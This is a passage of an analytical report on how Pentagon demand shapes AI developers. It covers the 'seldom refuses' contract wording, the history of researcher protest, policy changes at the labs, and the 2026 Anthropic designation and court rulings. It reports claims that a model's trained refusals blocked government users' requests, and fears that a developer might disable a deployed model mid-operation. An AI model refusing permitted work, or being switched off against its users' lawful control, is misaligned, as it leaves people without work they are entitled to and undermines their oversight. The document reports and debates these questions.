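A Justice Department lawyer who represents the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days later, the lawyer told The Intercept that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but could not say when. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

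OpenAI's explanation is plausible. Successive drafts of an amendment can easily have the same number, and a lawyer handling a records request may not know which one the parties signed. The paper of 6 February shows that OpenAI accepted some version of P00003, but not necessarily this wording. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, which it discloses to its readers. But the government confirmed the document before it changed its mind, and neither side has produced the text that it says is correct. The amendment of 27 February still has a heading for mission models, with everything under it blacked out. Releasing the final P00003 would probably settle the matter.

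Even if OpenAI is right, someone at the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refuses, though it is less clear what the phrase meant. Khlaaf thinks it probably meant a model with few or no safeguards. It could also have meant a model that avoids needless refusals, such as declining to summarise a captured bomb-making manual for a bomb-disposal unit. The released text includes no target rate or list of requests, so it doesn't strongly support either reading. OpenAI said in February that it was not giving the Pentagon models with their "guardrails off", and that it was unwilling to remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work. Both statements are compatible with some reduction in refusals.

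The number of refusals is also a poor measure of safety by itself. A model that refuses half of all harmless requests may still answer a dangerous one. To judge a military version, an evaluator would need to know which requests it refuses, who decided it should refuse them and whether the refusals work in practice. None of this is public for any of the four labs.

### What changes in a developer's priorities

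Military work gives a lab a reason to treat some refusals as defects. Engineers who work beside military users will hear about the tasks the model refused, and much less about harm to people far away who have no way to complain. This feedback can improve the product, since needless refusals are a fault, but it seldom includes the people whom a refusal might protect.

Within a year, OpenAI changed how it publicly described the limits on military use of its products. In June 2025 it wrote that all uses under its new agreement with the Defense Department "must be consistent with OpenAI's usage policies and guidelines". In February 2026 it described the safeguards on GenAI.mil as "supporting all lawful uses". The two statements concern different products, and OpenAI still listed some uses it would not allow. But Defense Secretary Hegseth had ordered in January 2026 that AI contracts include "any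 lawful use" language, so the department's terms are a likely reason for the change.

The Pentagon also rewards speed. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the four awards of 2025 allowed. Michael later said that when the rules on using AI had been unclear, "we just blew through that". The award to xAI also suggests that a public failure may not hurt a company's chances much. Albon recalled in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025) that xAI's Grok had produced a series of racist and antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler" shortly before the award. Officials may have chosen xAI before that happened, and they may have received assurances in private. Still, other labs could see that the incident had not stopped xAI from getting the same award ceiling as its rivals.

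Military demand can also make a developer more careful. A lab that wants to hold sensitive data has to meet security standards that many civilian customers would not require. OpenAI says it held back from classified work at first because its safeguards weren't ready, then worked hard on them so it could take part. If so, the prospect of a contract prompted safety work that might otherwise have waited, though only the company knows how much of it would have been done anyway for civilian customers.

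Building and maintaining the separate government versions also takes staff time, and engineers who move to a military command are unavailable for other work. OpenAI's promise to involve cleared safety researchers could make military systems safer, but it could also take scarce specialists away from the models that everyone else uses. None of the labs has published figures on how many staff it has moved.

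A lab may make these changes to win business it doesn't yet have. GAO found that the Pentagon doesn't know how many of its prototype agreements have directly led to production orders. So a company deciding how far to adapt its product can't look up how often such work leads to orders.

The military is also influencing these products at a later stage than it influenced Dragon. DARPA chose and funded research on continuous speech years before there was a product, whereas the frontier labs had already trained powerful models for civilian customers when the Pentagon signed its agreements. So far the visible changes are in separate military versions, contract language and the work of some staff. There is no public evidence that a lab has trained its main civilian model differently to suit the Pentagon.

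The benchmark datasets could change that. DARPA's speech tests influenced even researchers it did not fund. If the Pentagon's datasets become as influential inside the labs, it will matter a lot whether they count a justified refusal as correct or as an error.

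## Refusals by researchers and employees, and company rules on military use

Since at least the 1980s, some researchers have refused military funding and some engineers have refused to build what the military wanted. Usually someone else took the work, so the refusals had little effect on the Pentagon, but a few changed what a company was willing to sell.

### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

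In 1981 researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto started a mailing list about the danger of nuclear war. It grew into Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), whose history Finn and DuPont (2020) tell in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*. One founder, Severo Ornstein, had worked on SAGE, the Air Force's air defence network. Xerox's researchers were in a good position to protest because they could do computing research without applying to DARPA for funding. Their managers didn't support the activism, but they didn't threaten anyone over it.

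Members debated whether to argue that military computing was wrong or that it wouldn't work. They mostly argued that it wouldn't work, since that drew on their expertise. In 1984 Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman (who 40 years later co-wrote the study of Pentagon funding calls with Widder) published an assessment of Strategic Computing, DARPA's programme to build military systems around machine intelligence. They wrote that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations", and therefore opposed using AI for decisions where a mistake could be devastating.

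The land vehicle soon supported CPSR's technical objection by behaving differently when the shadows moved. But a technical objection gets weaker as the technology improves, and it gives engineers no guidance about a weapon that works. A funder can also treat the objection as a research topic and pay people to solve the problem. Many computer scientists supported Strategic Computing, some because it could change their field for generations, which CPSR feared.

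A major computing conference refused CPSR a booth, and some members lost professional opportunities for protesting because so much of the field depended on military money. The group still grew to 3,100 paying members in 21 chapters by 1988–89, before the end of the Cold War took away its main subject. CPSR did not stop Strategic Computing. Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* attributes the programme's end to slow technical progress, not to public fear of the technology. CPSR had more success with a smaller demand, when it led a campaign that made SEMATECH, a chip-making consortium partly funded by the Pentagon, consult environmental groups and trade unions.

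### Parnas and the missile shield

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, was a more awkward critic for the Pentagon because he did not object to military work. He had advised the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972 and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. In May 1985 the office in charge of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against Soviet nuclear missiles, asked him to join an advisory panel on computing. The panel paid $1,000 a day, he recalled in *SDI* (1988). He resigned on 28 June and sent the office eight short essays, which he published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

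Parnas began by explaining why software fails more often than bridges. Most traditional engineering products behave continuously, so a small change in the load produces a small change in the result, and an engineer who has tested a few loads can infer the results for loads in between. A program jumps between an enormous number of separate states. Nobody can test them all, and testing some of them reveals little about the others. Programmers therefore put software into service and repair it when it fails. He recalled that the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and that soldiers in Vietnam worked in computer trucks with debugging notes on the walls.

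A missile shield would not allow any of that:

- The program would have to tell warheads from decoys whose characteristics nobody could know until the attack.
- The enemy would destroy parts of the computer network, and nobody could predict which parts.
- No test could reproduce a full nuclear attack.
- The battle would be over in an hour or so, which left no time for repairs.

Parnas also rejected the proposed remedies. AI programs of the time relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work, and he wrote that these "do not yield systems that one can trust". He argued that mathematical proof would not help either, because the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and nobody could write the exact specification of a Soviet attack that a proof would need. Researchers have since verified much larger programs, including some of the software on DARPA's unmanned helicopter,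 so the limit on size no longer holds, but the missing specification is still as serious a problem as it was.

In his last essay, he answered people who had told him they knew the software could not be built but thought the programme should continue because it might pay for good research. He wrote that few of the Pentagon officials who judged applied research were successful researchers or experienced builders. He had seen talented professionals take approaches they thought unwise because a customer had asked for them. He also noted that every member of his panel stood to profit if the programme continued.

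The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* reported that some of his former colleagues said he had been too hasty, since the panel existed to explore such problems and try to solve them. They answered him in full that December in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), concluding that the software would be feasible within several years if the Pentagon designed the weapons and the software together. They proposed dividing the shield into parts that needed little coordination, so that engineers could test a small part and infer how the whole would perform.

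The panel agreed with Parnas that software faced firm limits of complexity and reliability, and it called battle management the "paramount strategic defense problem". They differed mainly over what counted as success. Parnas held the programme to Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which requires a shield that almost never fails. The panel thought early versions only had to stop enough warheads to make Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. A leaky shield might do that, and Parnas's argument is much weaker against such a shield. But the public had heard Reagan's promise, not the panel's more modest aim. The panel's testing plan also assumed that the parts would not all fail together, but an enemy would be looking for a trick that fooled all of them.

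Parnas repeated his case to a congressional committee that December, as Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*. Parnas was the first scientist hired by the missile defence office who was known to have quit. The government still spent $22 billion on the programme over eight years but never built the shield.

### Declining the money

Other researchers didn't apply for military funding. Benjamin Kuipers finished his doctorate in the late 1970s and found that the only funding available for his work was connected with smart cruise missiles. He turned it down and decided never to take military money for anything. Trinity News, a student newspaper in Dublin, quotes him as accepting that military agencies pay for some "virtuous research", but he refuses that funding too, because "a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful".

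Under this rule, a researcher takes no military money and so doesn't have to decide whether a project is basic or applied research, a distinction Widder and colleagues distrust. The usual reply is that the same agencies paid for the internet and much of AI, so a blanket refusal gives up a lot of good. Refusing also makes little difference to the funder, who can give the grant to the next applicant.

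Kuipers could refuse military money because civilian agencies such as NSF also funded AI. But the Pentagon supplied most federal funding for basic AI research in the mid-1980s, so if most researchers had done the same, the field would have had to shrink or find money elsewhere.

Objections to military involvement have spread to research on AI for games. In *The Social Responsibility of Game AI*, Cook (2021) looked through five years of papers from two conferences in the field and found 28 with military funding or military co-authors, 15 of them from the final year. He called the presence of military funders at a games conference "grossly inappropriate at best".

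### Google leaves Project Maven

Google had limited its military work before 2018. When DeepMind's founders sold their AI company to Google in 2014, they got Google to promise not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. After buying the robot maker Boston Dynamics, Google said it would honour existing military contracts but accept no new ones, as Gizmodo reported.

Most of Google's employees learned only in early 2018 that the company was working on Project Maven. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. Google answered that its software only flagged images for people to review. About a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would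 not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

Google lost little immediate revenue by giving up the contract, which was reportedly worth about $9 million at first. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in $137 billion that year. Internal emails suggested that such work might grow to $250 million a year, so Google was also giving up possible later business.

A week later Google published its AI Principles, promising not to build weapons or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to ...", or surveillance tools that violated international norms. This was less than the employees had asked for. Software that finds vehicles in drone footage doesn't injure anyone by itself, so a willing manager could have argued that Maven was within the rules. Google also said it would keep working with the armed forces on cybersecurity, training,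 and search and rescue.

The principles had some effect on later business. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. It also lacked some required security certifications, so it might have lost anyway. In 2022 it won a share of the contract's successor.

Defenders of military work thought the employees had judged the Pentagon unfairly. Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020) quotes Brian Schimpf of the weapons company Anduril, who complained of a belief in Silicon Valley "that the military shouldn't have these technologies". Better analysis of drone footage could also spare civilians whom a tired analyst might mistake for fighters. The Pentagon still got the technology because other companies took over the work, but the protest worried officials.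 Ryseff wrote in *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, a plan for a survey of engineers, that employee activism had "directly affected the Defense Department".

### How the companies' rules changed

Between January 2024 and February 2025 four leading developers loosened their rules on military use.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" uses | Customers may not "develop or use weapons"; the military ban is gone |
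| Anthropic, June 2024 | One use policy for all customers | Selected government agencies may use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis" |
| Meta, November 2024 | No use of its Llama models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" | The ban stays, but US agencies and their contractors may use Llama for "defense and national security applications" |
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | No list of forbidden uses; Google promises human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

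Google's change went furthest because it removed the promise about weapons altogether. Anthropic's was the narrowest. Its exceptions let agencies look for covert influence campaigns or signs of a coming attack, but the company still barred them from designing or using weapons and from malicious hacking.

OpenAI kept a ban on weapons, but the new wording left unclear what counted as one. A system that shoots down drones is a weapon in the ordinary sense of the word, so an outsider reading the policy could not have predicted that OpenAI would allow its work with Anduril on such systems. OpenAI considered this work defensive, and few people would object to protecting a base from an explosive drone.

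Meta's change is unusual because anyone can download Llama and run it independently, so the company can't monitor how an army uses the model or make the army stop.

### Testing the explanations

Three of the four companies appealed to democracy, competition with other countries or both. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote in Google's announcement that "democracies should lead in AI development". Meta cited American leadership. In an essay that October, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain a military advantage. OpenAI gave a more practical reason, saying its old ban had seemed to rule out useful work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA.

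Rivalry with China explains Meta's decision fairly well. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an older Llama model for military use. Meta's licence forbade this, but Meta could not prevent it, so the ban mainly held back armed forces that respected licences. The news also gave Meta a reason to look patriotic.

The same explanation works less well for Google. The Pentagon was already citing China in 2018, when Google gave up Maven and wrote its weapons pledge, so rivalry alone can't explain the reversal. Some AI researchers also seem to worry less about the rivalry than the public does. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked researchers how important it was to manage 13 problems. Reducing the risks of competition between the US and China came last, at 1.8 on a scale from 0 to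 3, while the American public had given it 2.5. The researchers may have scored it low because they doubted that governments and companies could manage the competition, not because they thought it unimportant.

The argument from democratic duty is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a country defends itself. That is a good reason for companies not to obstruct the armed forces, but it doesn't oblige them to sell the military every product for every purpose. Many Americans seem to agree. In a February 2026 poll of 1,976 adults commissioned by ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, 53% said companies should have the right to restrict their AI from uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

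Critics suspect that the companies changed their policies for money. The Next Web reports that the 2026 defence budget included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, and that the Pentagon has asked for $54.6 billion for a single autonomous warfare group in 2027. These figures came after the policy changes, and much of such budgets goes to drones and other hardware, but a company could have seen in 2024 that spending was rising. Revenue is a plausible motive for OpenAI and Google, which sell access to their models, but a weaker one for Meta, which was giving Llama away.

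The dates count against another suspicion, that the companies changed their rules to court President Trump. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all changed theirs while Joe Biden was president, Meta on the day before the 2024 election. Only Google acted after Trump took office, about two weeks later. In 2026 Amodei accused OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of "dictator-style praise to Trump", according to Fortune (2026). But Amodei competes with OpenAI and was in a bitter dispute with the administration, so he is hardly a neutral witness.

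The companies probably also influenced one another. By February 2025 Google's main American rivals had all accepted some national security work, so its pledge put it at a competitive disadvantage. Google's models had also become more general, and the "principal purpose" of a general-purpose model is harder to identify than that of a program for spotting trucks.

### What researchers and engineers accept

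Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers in September and October 2019, or 17% of the 3,030 they had contacted. All had published at one of the two leading machine learning conferences. A Pentagon social science programme helped pay for the survey, and Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the Pentagon's revision of its rules on autonomous weapons, helped design it.

The answers depended heavily on the application. Of those asked, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. On Maven, 59% supported Google's decision to leave and 9% opposed it. Nearly a third (31%) said they would resign or threaten to if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons.

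Two surveys of a wider group found less hostility. In 2019 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asked AI professionals in the United States about working on Pentagon projects, and 38% were positive, 39% neutral and 24% negative. Their most common reason for refusing was fear of causing harm, and the biggest attraction was the chance to do advanced research on hard problems. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), describing the work as a response to foreign threats did not seem to make people more willing to do it. Executives who hope to win over their staff by talking about China may therefore not succeed.

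The other survey came from RAND, which questioned 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. Most were comfortable with a wide range of military uses, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force unsupervised, according to CSET's comparison of the two studies. ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* reports that at least a third of those at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses. The Pentagon also paid for this study, as the study's data plan, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*, discloses.

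These two surveys may be unrepresentative because so few people replied. CSET received only 164 answers, from 1.4% of the people it approached, and RAND's response rate was 1.1%. People with strong feelings about the Pentagon are more likely to reply, and it isn't clear which side that favours. All three surveys are also at least five years old. But all three found that most people in the field distinguish between uses rather than reject all military work, and that they object most often to autonomous killing.

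### The letters of 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its contract's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Employees of its competitors took Anthropic's side. More than 100 Google AI workers wrote to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits. Dean had already expressed support for Anthropic's position, according to The Decoder. An open letter from Google and OpenAI employees, "We Will Not Be Divided", grew from about 225 signatures to nearly 900 by March. Unions and other groups representing workers at Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company made a similar appeal, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). Some Google and OpenAI employees later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

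Altman told his staff that OpenAI would seek the same limits as Anthropic. OpenAI then signed an agreement that allowed all lawful uses, which many people saw as a betrayal of that promise. Some customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned. Pressure from staff and customers led Altman to apologise for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and to say the company would renegotiate parts of it.

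On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The next day, news broke that Google had signed a deal for such work. The company told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the armed forces, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. His colleague Andreas Kirsch said he was "incredibly ashamed" and wondered how he was supposed to do his job that day, according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

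The letter kept gaining signatures, reaching about a thousand by early May, but Google went ahead with its contract. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Fortune that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee some protection against domestic surveillance and that Google's did not. This fits the idea that the louder protest at OpenAI won better terms, but the comparison is provisional because OpenAI had published only part of its contract.

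### When staff had leverage

Part of the difference between 2018 and 2026 was the share of employees who signed. The 3,000 people who first signed the Maven letter were between 3% and 4% of Alphabet's workforce. A thousand signatures in 2026 came to about 0.5% of a workforce that had more than doubled. The later signatories included many of the people who build Gemini, whom Google would find hard to replace, but few of them seem to have left. Nearly a third of researchers in the 2019 survey said they would resign or threaten to resign over autonomous weapons, but a contract that merely fails to rule out such weapons is a less obvious reason to leave a very well-paid job.

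Google had also made protest harder. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, and that layoffs across the industry had weakened employees' position. An anonymous DeepMind researcher said many staff did not know about the 2026 negotiations because the company never announced them internally. News that Google had signed came a day after the letter, whereas in 2018 employees had a named project to oppose and about a year before its contract expired.

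Management also had more to lose by refusing than before. When Google dropped Maven in 2018, it lost a small contract and some goodwill in Washington. By April 2026, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and several competitors had accepted the terms that Google's employees wanted it to reject. If Google had refused, the Pentagon could have used those competitors' models instead.

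The leaders' own statements sometimes helped the protesters. Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's limits before he signed, so employees and customers could hold him to what he had said. DeepMind's founders had more leverage in 2014 because they asked for their limits before the sale, when Google still needed their signatures. The employees who protested in 2018 won a written pledge but no say in whether Google kept it, so the company could delete it in 2025 without asking them.

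## The 2026 dispute over "any lawful use" terms

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 under terms that barred its use for two kinds of work. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop those limits, and when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon excluded it from defence work. The lawsuits that followed made private emails, memos and sworn statements public, so the case shows unusually clearly how a military customer can threaten an AI developer.

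### The January strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent senior officials and commanders a six-page AI strategy, in which the Department of War (2026) promised to become an "AI-first" fighting force. The strategy launched seven projects, including Swarm Forge, which looks for new ways of fighting with and against AI, and Agent Network, which develops AI agents for managing battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

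Hegseth gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to add "any lawful use" language to every contract for AI services. He wanted models free from use policies that "may limit lawful military applications". He also rejected models with ideological "tuning" and ordered benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days. He didn't explain how to distinguish this tuning from the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

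The strategy also required the Pentagon's AI office to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Quick updates can make military AI safer, since a newer model may fix an older one's faults. But 30 days is a short time to test a model for military work, and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials had to eliminate "blockers". He created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The target may also be unrealistic, since OpenAI and the Pentagon needed about six months to get ChatGPT onto GenAI.mil.

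### Anthropic's two limits

The Pentagon had made the same demand of Anthropic before the strategy appeared. In autumn 2025, during talks about whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, officials told the company to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's military terms were already looser than its civilian ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

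Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, traded emails and draft clauses from December to early March. Amodei wrote in January that the limits reflected how Anthropic's models behave and where they fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the military runs its operations. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

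Michael later said that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception. A commander under attack would hardly have time to wait for a technology company to answer the phone, though Anthropic may have considered the arrangement flexible. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

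Both sides also argued in public. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

### The ultimatum and the designation

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". But he said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and that none would ever hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats don't fit together well, since they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

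Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade every military contractor, supplier and partner to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law allowed this ban.

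Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days.

Civilian agencies acted even faster. The personnel office blocked Claude on 27 February, and the next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

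### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the break with Anthropic, then amended it in early March after staff and customers protested.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI, February | OpenAI, after the March amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | Military use policy with specific bans | All lawful purposes | Unchanged |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Unchanged |
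| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, as existing law defines the limits | No intentional surveillance of Americans inside the country, including with personal data bought from companies |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the NSA | May use Claude | No specific exclusion | Need a separate agreement |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, plus OpenAI's own safety systems in the cloud and cleared staff | Unchanged |

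The weapons clause adds little to the rules the Pentagon already had. Directive 3000.09 doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so a weapon that complies with the directive would probably comply with the clause. OpenAI argues that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so a later, looser directive would not weaken its protection. This could matter because the Pentagon is rewriting the directive. Even if OpenAI is right, the contract would be tied to the 2023 version, which doesn't specify how much human judgement is enough.

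The amendment made a bigger difference to surveillance. Much of the worry about AI surveillance concerns data that agencies can lawfully buy, which the February wording did little to address. The new wording covers such purchases, although the word "intentional" could still allow an agency to pick up information about Americans while looking for something else.

OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's general rule and still got terms fairly close to one of Anthropic's two limits. Officials may have objected less to a limit on surveillance than to a supplier claiming the right to set it. Or they may have been more generous because they had just lost one supplier and didn't want to lose another. Michael's email of 4 March suggests that the remaining gap with Anthropic was small too. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival that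 had just taken his customer.

The seven other companies that joined the Pentagon's classified networks in May also accepted "lawful operational use", but whether any of them negotiated limits like OpenAI's isn't public. The June presidential memorandum bars companies from disabling military AI, a rule that would be hard to reconcile with a contract that lets a developer suspend service when a customer breaks the developer's use policy. An agency with such a contract would probably have to renegotiate or end it.

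### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon has a strong argument from democratic authority. Congress and the president decide what the armed forces may do, and the courts enforce those decisions. Voters can replace politicians who decide badly, but they can't vote out the chief executive of an AI company. If every supplier wrote its own rules, a headquarters with five models would have to keep track of five lists of forbidden tasks, any of which could change when a company got new owners.

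Officials also worry that a restricted model may fail during an operation. An officer may not know whether a task counts as mass surveillance and lose time while lawyers argue about it. Joel Thayer, of a think tank founded by former Trump officials, makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to work with it, but thinks a supplier of vital technology creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses.

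Anthropic's argument about weapons is that Claude can't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. A developer has usually seen its model fail in ways that the customer hasn't. Anthropic sees its limit as similar to an aircraft maker's maximum speed, which doesn't challenge the Air Force's authority. But an air force can check a speed limit in flight tests, and the Pentagon likewise tests each version of Claude. If those tests one day showed that the model was reliable enough, this argument would no longer support the ban.

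Anthropic argues that surveillance law is out of date. Agencies don't need a warrant to buy records of where people go and what they read online. In the past nobody had time to go through all these records, but a capable model could combine them into a profile of almost anyone. Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Anthropic is probably right that surveillance law has gaps, but whether to close them is a political question, so the Pentagon's appeal to elected authority is strongest here. Anthropic has a better claim to set a limit on weapons use, because it knows things about its product that Congress and the Pentagon may not. In either case, the Pentagon's argument justifies buying from someone else, but it is a much weaker justification for telling other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic.

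### The California rulings

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March. One law, passed in 2010, lets the defence secretary exclude risky suppliers from national security systems. The other, from 2018, gives the heads of all agencies a similar power over information technology, and Congress requires challenges to its use to go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic (2026) explained in its opening brief there why it had to bring two cases.

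On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law. On 27 August she ruled all three unlawful. She agreed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, but concluded that it had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the government, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

Lin drew much of her evidence from the government's own words. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was dealing with the Pentagon "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years, given the company a Top Secret clearance and recorded no supply chain concern before March. The government replied that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin didn't believe this, partly because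 officials had threatened a designation only after the dispute became public.

This is good evidence that the criticism mattered, but it is harder to say how much, because Anthropic refused the contract terms and criticised the Pentagon at about the same time, and Michael objected to both in his memo.

Lin also found that the government should have warned Anthropic and heard its side first, because the company could have corrected a basic mistake. Michael feared in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, but the company has no access to the models once they are in use. On 17 March, Michael swore that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off. A week later, he mentioned only the risk that the company might hide a fault in a future version.

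In Lin's view, the designation also failed to satisfy the 2010 law. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or "subvert" a system, which she read as covering secret attacks, not a company's open position on a contract. The law also requires the secretary to consider less drastic measures, but the record contained no discussion of any. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the department's intelligence chief, but Michael had written it himself while negotiating with Anthropic.

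Lin didn't accept all of Anthropic's claims. She rejected its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and dismissed claims against several agencies that had done nothing or had taken only temporary steps. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The Washington ruling

Anthropic did worse in Washington from the start. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon gets vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

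On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a security risk. He pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute about whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation already under way. The Pentagon therefore couldn't be sure that Claude would work when needed.

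The majority rejected the free speech claim because it thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic had refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. It also thought the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object afterwards. The 2018 law lets an agency delay notice when national security is urgently at stake.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Clearinghouse's summary. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice by the company, Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

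The majority's point about unpredictability doesn't depend on malice. Anthropic trains Claude to weigh broad principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy, and it is hard to predict how a model will apply them to a new situation. But the evidence that this had hurt the military looks weak. The refusals Judge Lin described happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the civilian version of Claude. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the disputed operation.

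### Why the courts disagreed

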